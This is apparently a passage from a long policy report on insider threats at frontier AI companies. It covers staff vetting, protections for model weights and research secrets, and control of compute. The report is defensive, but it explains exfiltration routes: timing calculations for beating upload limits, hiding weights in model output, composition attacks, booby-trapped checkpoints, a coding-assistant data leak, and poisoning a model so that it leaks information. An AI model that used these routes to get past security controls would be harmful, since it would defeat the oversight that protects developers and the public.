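The employer must keep the screening records for five years. An American AI company does not have to apply this section to its staff in California, so the section is only an example it could follow for domestic vetting.

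Like BIS's test for foreign offices, this one presumes a risk based on an employee's contacts, not nationality alone. The countries concerned include China, so a Chinese researcher who visits and phones relatives there could be presumed a risk without knowing anyone who wants the company's secrets. If the company counted every such contact, the test would exclude almost the same people as a ban on Chinese nationals. The company therefore has to consider who the contacts are, what they might want and whether they could put pressure on the employee.

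Just Security suggests vetting the few people who can move raw weights under an adapted version of the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD-4, 2017), which American officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, finances, criminal conduct, drug use and outside activities. Officials weigh favourable and unfavourable evidence about a person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether it exposes them to blackmail. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

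A private employer cannot copy SEAD-4 in full. Its first guideline concerns allegiance to the United States, which a Canadian researcher does not owe. Others concern sexual behaviour and psychological conditions, and a company that asked about these could easily break employment law. Just Security recommends using foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors. The guideline on protected information may be at least as useful, because it covers proprietary secrets as well as government ones. It lists storing them in an unauthorised place as a warning sign, which would have applied to Ding's uploads to a personal account.

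### The five tiers of the SL5 draft

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has more tiers because it aims to protect AI companies from the most capable states. A company that follows it gives every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of model weights, and reviews these levels each year. The level depends on the position's access, so a junior engineer could need more vetting than a vice-president.

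Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government clearance form. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
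| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Closer than SenL-2 | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Similar interviews, with checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

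Thiergart and colleagues leave the details, including the restrictions on former employees, to a separate framework. A company can require a former custodian to keep its secrets, but it would struggle to stop that person from joining a rival. California generally does not enforce non-compete agreements.

The time between screenings falls only from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 at the highest. Ding did most of his copying at Google in less than a year, so an employee could start and finish a similar theft between two SenL-5 screenings. Organisations therefore have to rely on monitoring to catch most problems that arise after hiring. The draft also requires a new screening when monitoring turns up a warning sign or someone moves to a job with a higher level.

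The draft assigns levels by access to protected models and critical infrastructure, which works better for weights than for research secrets that people carry in their heads. A researcher who understands an unpublished training method but cannot open the weights might receive a fairly low level. Yet vetting matters more for this researcher than for a weight custodian, because technical controls can also restrain the custodian. A company would have to grade positions by what the people in them know as well as by which systems they can open.

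### Second jobs, investments and government ties

Many outside affiliations are harmless, but a company can judge them only if it knows about them. SEAD-4 offers a starting point for deciding what employees should disclose. It treats any job or service with a foreign government, organisation or national, paid or unpaid, as a possible concern. This would normally cover a post under a foreign government's talent programme, which recruits researchers with money, laboratories or jobs. SEAD-4 also covers substantial business, financial or property interests in a foreign country or a foreign-owned business. Failing to disclose a tie when required is a separate concern, even if the tie itself would have been acceptable.

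These guidelines largely ignore American rivals because they are meant to protect the government. An AI company also has to ask about second jobs at domestic competitors, shares in start-ups that could use its research, and paid advice to investors. It may want to ask about applications as well as appointments, because an application, such as Ding's to a talent programme in Shanghai, reveals something about a person's plans even if it doesn't lead to an appointment.

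Disclosure rules depend heavily on employees' honesty. Ding, for example, did not tell Google about his two companies. For its most sensitive staff, a company could search business registers, patent filings and conference programmes instead of relying on an annual form. These searches would miss a secret payment or an informal promise to a foreign official.

When officials learn of a hidden tie, SEAD-4 directs them to consider whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and has changed their behaviour. They must also consider suspending access while they decide. The person can sometimes resolve the problem by giving up the outside work once told it conflicts with the job. Officials can also allow access on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

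An AI company has good reason to suspend an employee's access before investigating. Ding, for example, downloaded stolen files again after Google's investigator questioned him. Suspension does not have to lead to dismissal. A company should probably treat people who disclose outside ties more gently than people it catches hiding them, because employees with harmless ties would learn to hide them if every disclosure ended a career.

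### Who owns the customer?

Customers and suppliers can also have outside affiliations. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by buying through a majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that such subsidiaries could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

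The ban resembles BIS's suspended 50 per cent rule, but BIS looks at whether the owners are on a restricted list, while Anthropic looks at where they are based. The thresholds also differ slightly, so a joint venture in which a Chinese company on a restricted list holds exactly half would fall under BIS's rule but not under Anthropic's percentage test.

An ownership threshold is easy to apply if the ownership records are accurate. It can miss an investor who holds 40 per cent and has a veto over major decisions, or one who hides behind another shareholder. It also does not screen individuals. An engineer at an American-owned customer may have an undisclosed foreign employer, just as an engineer at the AI company may, but the AI company normally has no right to vet the customer's staff.

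A developer has more control over its suppliers. The control catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on includes foreign ownership, control or influence in its supplier reviews. The SL5 draft also assigns Sensitivity Levels to engineers at outside companies who work on critical components. Otherwise, a company could vet its own staff carefully and then give a contractor similar access after a basic check.

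### What AI companies say they do

Several AI companies have hired former intelligence and law-enforcement officers. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

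The companies also restrict access to parts of their offices. OpenAI separates public and private meeting rooms and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas. At Meta, most employees cannot enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. That description could fit a short background check or a programme close to SenL-5. Some of the other details came from people familiar with the companies' plans, not from documents outsiders could check.

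Experienced staff may help a company recognise how foreign services recruit people, but the company can still miss threats. Mahairas had been at OpenAI for about a year when staff found the hidden recorder. If the charge against Alfozan is true, better vetting would have helped only if his past contained some sign of what he would do.

### Government help with vetting

The US government holds information about foreign agents that companies lack, and it has offered to help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until early October, to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence about threats, and joint exercises that simulate attacks.

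The memorandum commits the agencies to develop partnerships but not to vet anyone. Companies can decline to take part, and they cannot sue for help because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. Some may also be wary of the agencies involved. Anthropic, for example, was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the memorandum appeared.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep its counterintelligence files and give companies only a recommendation about each person's access. This would protect the government's sources, but an employee might lose a job because of an accusation that neither they nor their manager could examine. Under SEAD-4, a person denied a clearance may have a right to a formal review. A vetting partnership would need a similar review, because otherwise an error in a file could count against a researcher at one company after another.

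### Privacy and the right to see a report

California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, limits background checks through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). An employer that hires an outside firm to run a check must describe it in writing to the person being checked, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, drew on a career at the CIA and on work at the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage. Just Security reports Lyons's complaint that ICRAA can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because it lets job candidates see counterintelligence assessments of themselves that they should not see. A real agent could learn from an assessment which contact had aroused suspicion and warn the other contacts.

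The right to a copy also protects innocent people. An applicant who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list may be able to correct the mistake only by seeing the report. Just Security proposes that Congress override the relevant state procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Companies could also use their own investigators, since this part of ICRAA applies to reports from outside firms, though other privacy rules would still limit those investigations.

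Monitoring after hiring raises similar problems. Thiergart and colleagues adopt guidance on insider threats from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, which recommends combining computer logs with personnel records. NIST cites evidence that open discontent or repeated conflict with colleagues often precedes some kinds of insider crime. It also warns of serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. An employee who keeps objecting to the company's safety decisions may look disgruntled to a security team, so such monitoring could discourage legitimate criticism. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether companies could carry out the proposed monitoring in California, or in Illinois, which restricts the collection of biometric data such as fingerprints.

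### Discrimination and foreign talent

Federal law generally forbids employers to choose staff by national origin. It also protects US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. Yet a company that handles controlled technology has to know which employees are foreign persons and what their nationalities are. BIS says only that the details it needs normally come from a CV or the company's background checks, and that the EAR do not regulate employment. The employer has to work out how to ask without breaking other laws. It can lower the risk by making the hiring decision first and using nationality only to decide whether the job needs an export licence.

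Graded vetting helps because a company can ask everyone at the same level the same questions. An American who receives money from a foreign company then has to disclose it, as a Chinese colleague would. But even identical questions about foreign relatives and travel take immigrants longer to answer and lead to more follow-up interviews for them.

If these burdens drove foreign researchers away, American AI companies could lose many of their best people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29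 per cent five years earlier. MacroPolo estimated that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions.

These figures are good evidence that the field as a whole depends on foreign talent, but weaker evidence about frontier companies, whose employees may differ from the people who publish at conferences.

In response to the concern about losing talent, Just Security argues that careful vetting lets companies keep foreign staff whom a simpler rule would exclude. Most would face only a status and list check, while a smaller group with sensitive access would face deeper reviews. China recruits actively through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country. A company that asked only its Chinese staff about such offers would miss those researchers and give its Chinese staff a reason to accept an offer.

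### Can private vetting stop a state?

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state. They call their five tiers the closest a private company can practically get to a government clearance, but they list whether private vetting is adequate among the draft's main open questions. Companies may need classified contracts, access to government information or new legal powers.

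A hostile intelligence service can choose a recruit with a clean record, supply false referees, or approach an employee who was honest when hired. An employer that relies on public records and interviews has little chance of discovering a relationship that a professional service has carefully hidden. Vetting is even harder for foreign hires and overseas offices, where records differ between countries, and the draft has no equivalent standard for them yet.

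Some security specialists want the government to do more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the strongest protections for AI, including in personnel security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

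Government vetting also fails. Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow for nine years while holding a clearance at the CIA. Access to intelligence files would improve a company's chances of finding a spy, but the company would still have to plan for one it had missed. The SL5 draft therefore requires two authorised people to approve any operation on protected weights, at least one of whom must have passed the SenL-5 checks.

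## How are model weights and research secrets protected from the staff who work with them?

Companies protect model weights mainly with technical barriers, because weights can stay on a few locked machines. Research secrets cannot be confined this way, so companies protect them mainly by limiting what each employee learns.

### Limiting who can touch the weights

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their work requires. RAND expects companies to follow this rule even at SL1, the lowest of its five security levels. At SL2, companies also store weights only on central servers and log every sensitive interaction. They keep track of copies too, because a thief needs only one forgotten, weakly protected backup to steal the weights.

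SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders. At this level, authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For example, a researcher who wants to retrain a model might submit data and settings to a server, which does the training and returns test scores but never the weights. RAND also advises keeping this software's code small and simple, so that a thief has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

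The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Restricted interfaces make a cut less disruptive, because researchers who can run experiments through them rarely need the weights file itself.

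### Two approvals and a list of permitted programs

Dual authorisation stops one person from carrying out a sensitive action alone. RAND introduces it for weights at SL3, and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also applies it to the encryption keys that unlock them. A company can enforce it by splitting a key between two people, so that neither can open the file alone, or by using software that holds a request until a second person approves it. A split key is harder to bypass, because an administrator might be able to alter the approval software but cannot recreate the missing half.

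The rule works best when the person making a request cannot choose who approves it. Suppose that 2 of a company's 50 weight custodians are disloyal. If the company picks two custodians at random, the chance of picking both disloyal ones is 1 in 1,225. If a disloyal custodian can choose the second approver, the two will succeed whenever they know about each other's disloyalty. The draft includes advice from the US standards agency NIST to consider rotating these duties. Rotation makes collusion harder to arrange, but it does not help if the second person approves requests without reading them.

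Companies can also allow only approved programs to run on machines with access to the weights, so an insider cannot simply write a short script to copy them. The SL5 draft requires each approved program to pass testing and carry a digital signature, which the machine checks before running the program.

An attacker may still be able to misuse approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", which extract data by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. They note that current systems have no way to prevent this. One proposed remedy is to make the chip check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to merge them into a single program that reviewers have examined as a whole.

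### How long would it take to copy the weights?

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the protected system, so that the size of the weights works against a thief.

A thief copying a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes (2 × 10^12 bytes) must move 1.6 × 10^13 bits, at eight bits per byte. This takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, and 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, at 1 megabit (10^6 bits) per second. The table also shows the times for a copy compressed to a quarter of the original size.

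| Outbound speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A thief could compress the model weights by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy would lose some precision but might still perform well enough to be worth stealing. A company that bases its limit on the original file size could therefore overestimate its safety by a factor of four.

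Slow leaks are a problem mainly when the limit on outgoing traffic is high. A thief who wants to avoid notice might use only a tenth of the permitted traffic. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying the full file would then take about five years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Under a limit of 100 megabits per second, copying it would take 18.5 days. The company also has to cap the total across all its connections, because ten cables limited to 1 megabit per second each can together carry 10 megabits per second.

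The calculation does not apply to someone who can walk out with a drive. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a network limit is of little use without searches at the door and control over who can connect a device. The calculation also does not apply to an administrator who can raise the limit, so RAND recommends that hardware enforce it at SL4. The SL5 draft requires this hardware cap to hold even if every attempt to detect the theft fails.

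### Can staff and customers still use the model?

A bandwidth limit is practical only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed case for upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). His argument rests on the ratio between the amount of text a model generates and the number of values in its weights. A model with a trillion values, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 2 terabytes. Under a common rule of thumb, its developer would train it on about 20 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) for each value, or 20 trillion tokens. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to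 100 times as much text as it was trained on, and perhaps less. A company that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training.

If the model generates as many tokens as it trained on, at roughly 10 bits per token, its lifetime output would total 25 terabytes, more than 12 times the size of the weights. A thief could hide a copy of the weights in that traffic, so Greenblatt proposed compressing the output with a second, weaker model whose theft would matter less.

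Copies of the weaker model would be on both sides of the boundary. Both copies would predict the next token, and the protected side would send only the information needed to correct the prediction. Easily predicted tokens would require sending almost no data. Greenblatt thought this might, optimistically, reduce the output to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the lifetime total would be 0.25 terabytes, an eighth of the size of the weights, and a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow 10 million tokens per second.

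In February 2024, before AI agents became common, Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to breach physical security. He put the chance that they would be a useful extra defence at about 60 per cent. An agent that works for hours can generate far more text than a chatbot answering a question, which increases the output relative to the size of the weights. But much of that text is intermediate reasoning, which the company can keep inside the boundary.

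A thief would also struggle to use all the permitted traffic, because hiding pieces of the weights in real answers would probably make the answers worse, and users might notice. Greenblatt adds that the company could regularly rearrange the model's internal parts without changing its answers. Pieces copied in different weeks would then not fit together without extra work.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that bandwidth limits work only when the weights are much larger than the outputs, and say that a company otherwise needs other controls. They don't specify a limit, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. To reduce traffic, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out.

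### Weight enclaves and their cost to research

The SL5 draft combines these measures in weight enclaves, isolated systems that hold a company's most sensitive models. Each enclave sits inside a larger development network with no internet connection. The enclave contains the machines that need direct access to the weights, including those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Other research happens in the larger network, where staff and AI agents can run new code more freely.

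At least two authorised people must always be present in the rooms that house this network. This rule prevents someone from being alone with a server and removing a drive, a risk that dual authorisation of commands does not cover. Anyone without the highest level of vetting, including repair workers, needs a continuous escort. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices or make video calls, and the rooms generally have no windows. Nobody could do this work from home, but a company could build a protected office in San Francisco and connect it to a distant data centre.

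The ban on interactive coding inside enclaves may frustrate researchers most. Many of them work by typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. In an enclave, every program must be tested and signed before it runs. If approval took an hour, a ten-step investigation would mean ten hours of waiting. Researchers could develop the code on a weaker model outside the enclave, but some of what they want to study may appear only in the strongest one. The waiting could slow safety research as much as work on new capabilities.

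Distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites, may become impossible because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. For the 2-terabyte model above, a full set of updates at the same precision would also be 2 terabytes and would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The draft bars direct network links between enclaves in different buildings and requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit.

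Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative solution, in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Delivering 2 terabytes a day would average 185 megabits per second, far more than the cable would allow. However, current methods usually exchange updates much more often than once a day. Each delivery would also give a dishonest courier a chance to steal the drive, though they would still need the encryption key to read it. The draft lists distributed training among its main open questions.

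Customers could not directly use a model on this network, because the network contains no public systems. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. RAND warned in 2024 that serving models to the public at SL5 would need further research and new hardware.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. Smaller prototypes that run models but do not train them from scratch would come first. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Some of the work has to start years earlier, because companies cannot add secure buildings or new chip features at short notice.

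### What developers say they have in place

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard. They included two-party authorisation for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on staff devices, and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower those limits until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult.

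ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. The standard did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In February 2026, Anthropic still could not defend against state-backed insiders.

Nevo criticised the 2025 safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind planned to use SL2 for models that could bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", although RAND says SL2 does not protect against insiders. DeepMind recommended stricter levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. According to Nevo, OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The frameworks described the companies' plans as models improved, so a weak commitment does not prove that a company's security at the time was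 equally weak.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, and Thiergart noted that the companies do not publish this information. The talk is undated, so it is weak evidence of their position in December 2026. If the estimate was right, many companies were only beginning to adopt the first set of controls that RAND designed with insiders in mind.

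### Forty-four ways to steal a research secret

The most detailed guidance on protecting research secrets comes from the RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The researchers reviewed past cases and consulted 20 experts, half of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts judged which attack methods each class of attacker could use and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong.

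Most of the experts specialised in security. The study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel was better placed to judge attacks than to predict how much a restriction would slow a research team.

The researchers identified 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. They added six for research secrets:

- watching or listening from outside a building
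- placing recording devices inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- obtaining information from former employees
- drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information.

Most of the additions depend on seeing, hearing or talking to people. These methods are of little use for stealing terabytes of weights, but a few sentences or a diagram may reveal a training method. Even a closed window may not protect a conversation. The study cites a 2014 experiment in which MIT researchers recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as crisp packets, vibrating with the sound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the list in July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room.

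The experts rated human and process weaknesses as highly feasible to exploit for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also gave attacks through open-source software high scores at every level, because AI developers build on so much of it. They rated hardware tampering as much harder for weaker attackers.

### The five levels for research secrets

Each of RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) adds to the measures in the levels below it and assumes that the company has taken the matching measures to protect its weights.

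| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices, private AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need the information, encrypted devices, formal exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, limits on copying and screenshots, no personal devices or removable drives, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
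| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, soundproof rooms, searches on leaving, travel approval | Severe |
| ISL5 | Physically separate sites, government-style clearances, no remote work on secrets, possibly housing on site | Security takes priority over convenience and keeping systems running |

Some ISL3 and ISL4 measures address the way Linwei Ding copied Google's files through a notes application. ISL3 limits copying between applications. At ISL4, the operating system marks sensitive files, passes the mark on to copies and exports, and blocks all of these from reaching unauthorised destinations. These controls might have stopped Ding's uploads, but they would not stop someone from memorising a page.

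ISL4 also includes canary traps. The company gives employees slightly different versions of a document, for instance by changing a training setting. If one version appears at a competitor, investigators know whose copy leaked, which helps them identify the thief. This does not recover the secret, and employees may waste time if they use an altered setting by mistake.

For ISL5, RAND suggests restricting the most sensitive secrets to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, and not routinely sharing them with foreign staff. This would make nationality a test for access again. At an American AI company, it could exclude some of the researchers who developed the methods.

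### Following one training method through a company

Compartmentalisation gives each person access only to the information their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power, which could save hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the training data.

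Without any controls, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the training team's code and documents, so a thief needs only one employee's password to steal them.

At ISL2, Chen has no access to the training team's files. Her manager asks the team's leader on her behalf, and the leader sends a summary of how the results vary with the data that omits the method. This arrangement costs little, but it relies on managers to judge correctly what each person needs.

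ISL3 formalises this custom. Each compartment has a codename, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. Someone on the training team writes the summary for Chen, and the company records its transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information. An employee who tried to collect secrets from many teams would produce similar records and alerts.

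At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her. The two compartments use different encryption keys, so a thief who controlled every server on Chen's side could read her summary but not the training team's files. At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the method. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a controlled drive.

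Meetings can undo this separation if people discuss the method where others can hear. RAND therefore recommends soundproof rooms at ISL4, and at ISL5 staff may discuss the secrets only in approved areas. Executives are harder to restrict because they need results from several teams to plan the next model. A recorder in their meeting room could capture information from several compartments.

An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal secrets to staff who aren't allowed to see them. For example, an employee might ask an ordinary programming question and receive part of a secret method in reply. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the assistant to files that the person using it may open. Outsiders can exploit such tools too. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from private projects. Under RAND's ISL4,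 staff who work with sensitive secrets also may not use outside companies' cloud-based coding assistants.

The people who invented the method still know all of it. A company can use exit interviews and non-disclosure agreements to remind them of their duties, but it cannot remove the knowledge when they leave. Compartments mean that each person leaves knowing less. A state that wanted secrets from five fully separated compartments would have to recruit someone in each one or break into it, instead of relying on a single well-placed employee.

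### The cost to collaboration

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ISL5 ban on working in several top compartments particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. In the example, Chen has to rely on someone else's summary to make decisions about data. If the writer leaves out a detail without realising that it matters, Chen may choose the wrong data. She may also miss a mistake in the method that she would have seen in the full version.

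RAND's experts agreed that companies need compartments and strong personnel security, and largely agreed on the measures at ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about advanced physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The recorder at OpenAI had been plugged in behind a television, so it supports searching meeting rooms but is not evidence for electronic shielding.

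The experts also disagreed about measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that stopping a capable state required strong, expensive controls, but they differed over whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost. RAND takes no position on which secrets deserve protection and acknowledges that sharing some may benefit society.

RAND suggests tighter compartments for secret methods that work in many kinds of model or will stay valuable for a long time. For example, a company could use ISL4 controls for a training method it expects to rely on for years, and ISL2 controls for one that competitors will probably discover within weeks.

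## How is access to chips and computing time controlled inside an organisation?

Researchers at an AI company usually use its chips remotely. They log in to a cluster and submit a job, which is a program plus a request for a certain number of chips for a certain time. Whoever controls the accounts and the job queue therefore decides who can use the company's computing power. The chips themselves also need physical protection, because an insider at a server maker or data centre may be able to divert them.

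### Accounts, queues and quotas

Every job goes through a scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run, on which machines and in what order. Slurm, an open-source scheduler, is common on supercomputers. The scheduler can check that the user belongs to the project named in the request, and that the project may use that part of the cluster and has enough computing time left. It then runs the job under the user's identity, so the program can normally open only the files the user may open.

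Companies often set quotas in chip-hours. A job that uses 512 chips for 48 hours takes 24,576 chip-hours, which would cost about $49,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A team with a monthly quota of 100,000 chip-hours could run four such jobs. Companies set quotas mainly to share out scarce chips, but a quota also limits how much computing time one dishonest user can take.

The scheduler's log records who submitted a job, when it ran and how many chips it used, but not what the job was for. To track this, a company can require staff to cite an approved experiment in every request, then check whether the program matches it. If a team shares an account, the log doesn't show which person submitted the job. The same problem arises when AI agents start jobs, unless each agent has its own account and a named employee is responsible for it.

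Administrators can often read other people's files, move a job up the queue and, on a badly designed system, edit the logs. A company can limit these powers by granting them for a few hours at a time, requiring a second person to approve risky commands, and copying the logs to a machine that the cluster's administrators cannot change.

### Private jobs and resold time

An employee who trains a private model on the company's cluster has a valid account and may stay within the team's quota, and the job can look like any other experiment. Code that isn't found in any company project, or model files sent to an unfamiliar address, are better clues than account or quota records. Reselling computing time leaves similar traces, because the customer has to send in data and receive results.

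In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 of computing time to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. An insider with access to AI chips might get a much better return by selling time on them, since a customer who cannot legally buy the chips may pay well for it.

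### The ByteDance intern

Sabotage is harder to spot than theft of computing time, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons. The best-known accusation concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

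ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training jobs. It said that the reported losses were greatly exaggerated and that the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. In a later notice to staff, it said the attacks took place in June and July and that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

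ByteDance said the intern, Tian Keyu, denied the accusation and blamed other interns. In November 2024 the company sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. No court had ruled by the end of that year. In December a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference, so the job title "intern" was a poor guide to what Tian could do on a cluster.

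An anonymous page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly written by colleagues whose work had suffered, gave more detail. It alleged that the intern had altered shared software, stopped other people's jobs at random and hidden code in checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model. The intern also allegedly attended meetings about the failures and adjusted the attacks to avoid the fixes. ByteDance did not confirm these details, but the checkpoint method is technically plausible. A common checkpoint file format can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, so an attacker may need only permission to write to a shared folder.

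A company can reduce this risk by using a file format that stores only numbers and letting users change only their own files. It can also keep digital fingerprints of shared software, which reveal any alteration. Quotas would have helped little here, because a few lines of code can ruin a job that runs on someone else's quota.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest insider case involving physical chips concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who is a US citizen, and two Taiwanese citizens, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists Chang as a fugitive.

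Prosecutors say the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest, and about $510 million of American-assembled systems went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the company's purchases, and the value of what reached China may be lower.

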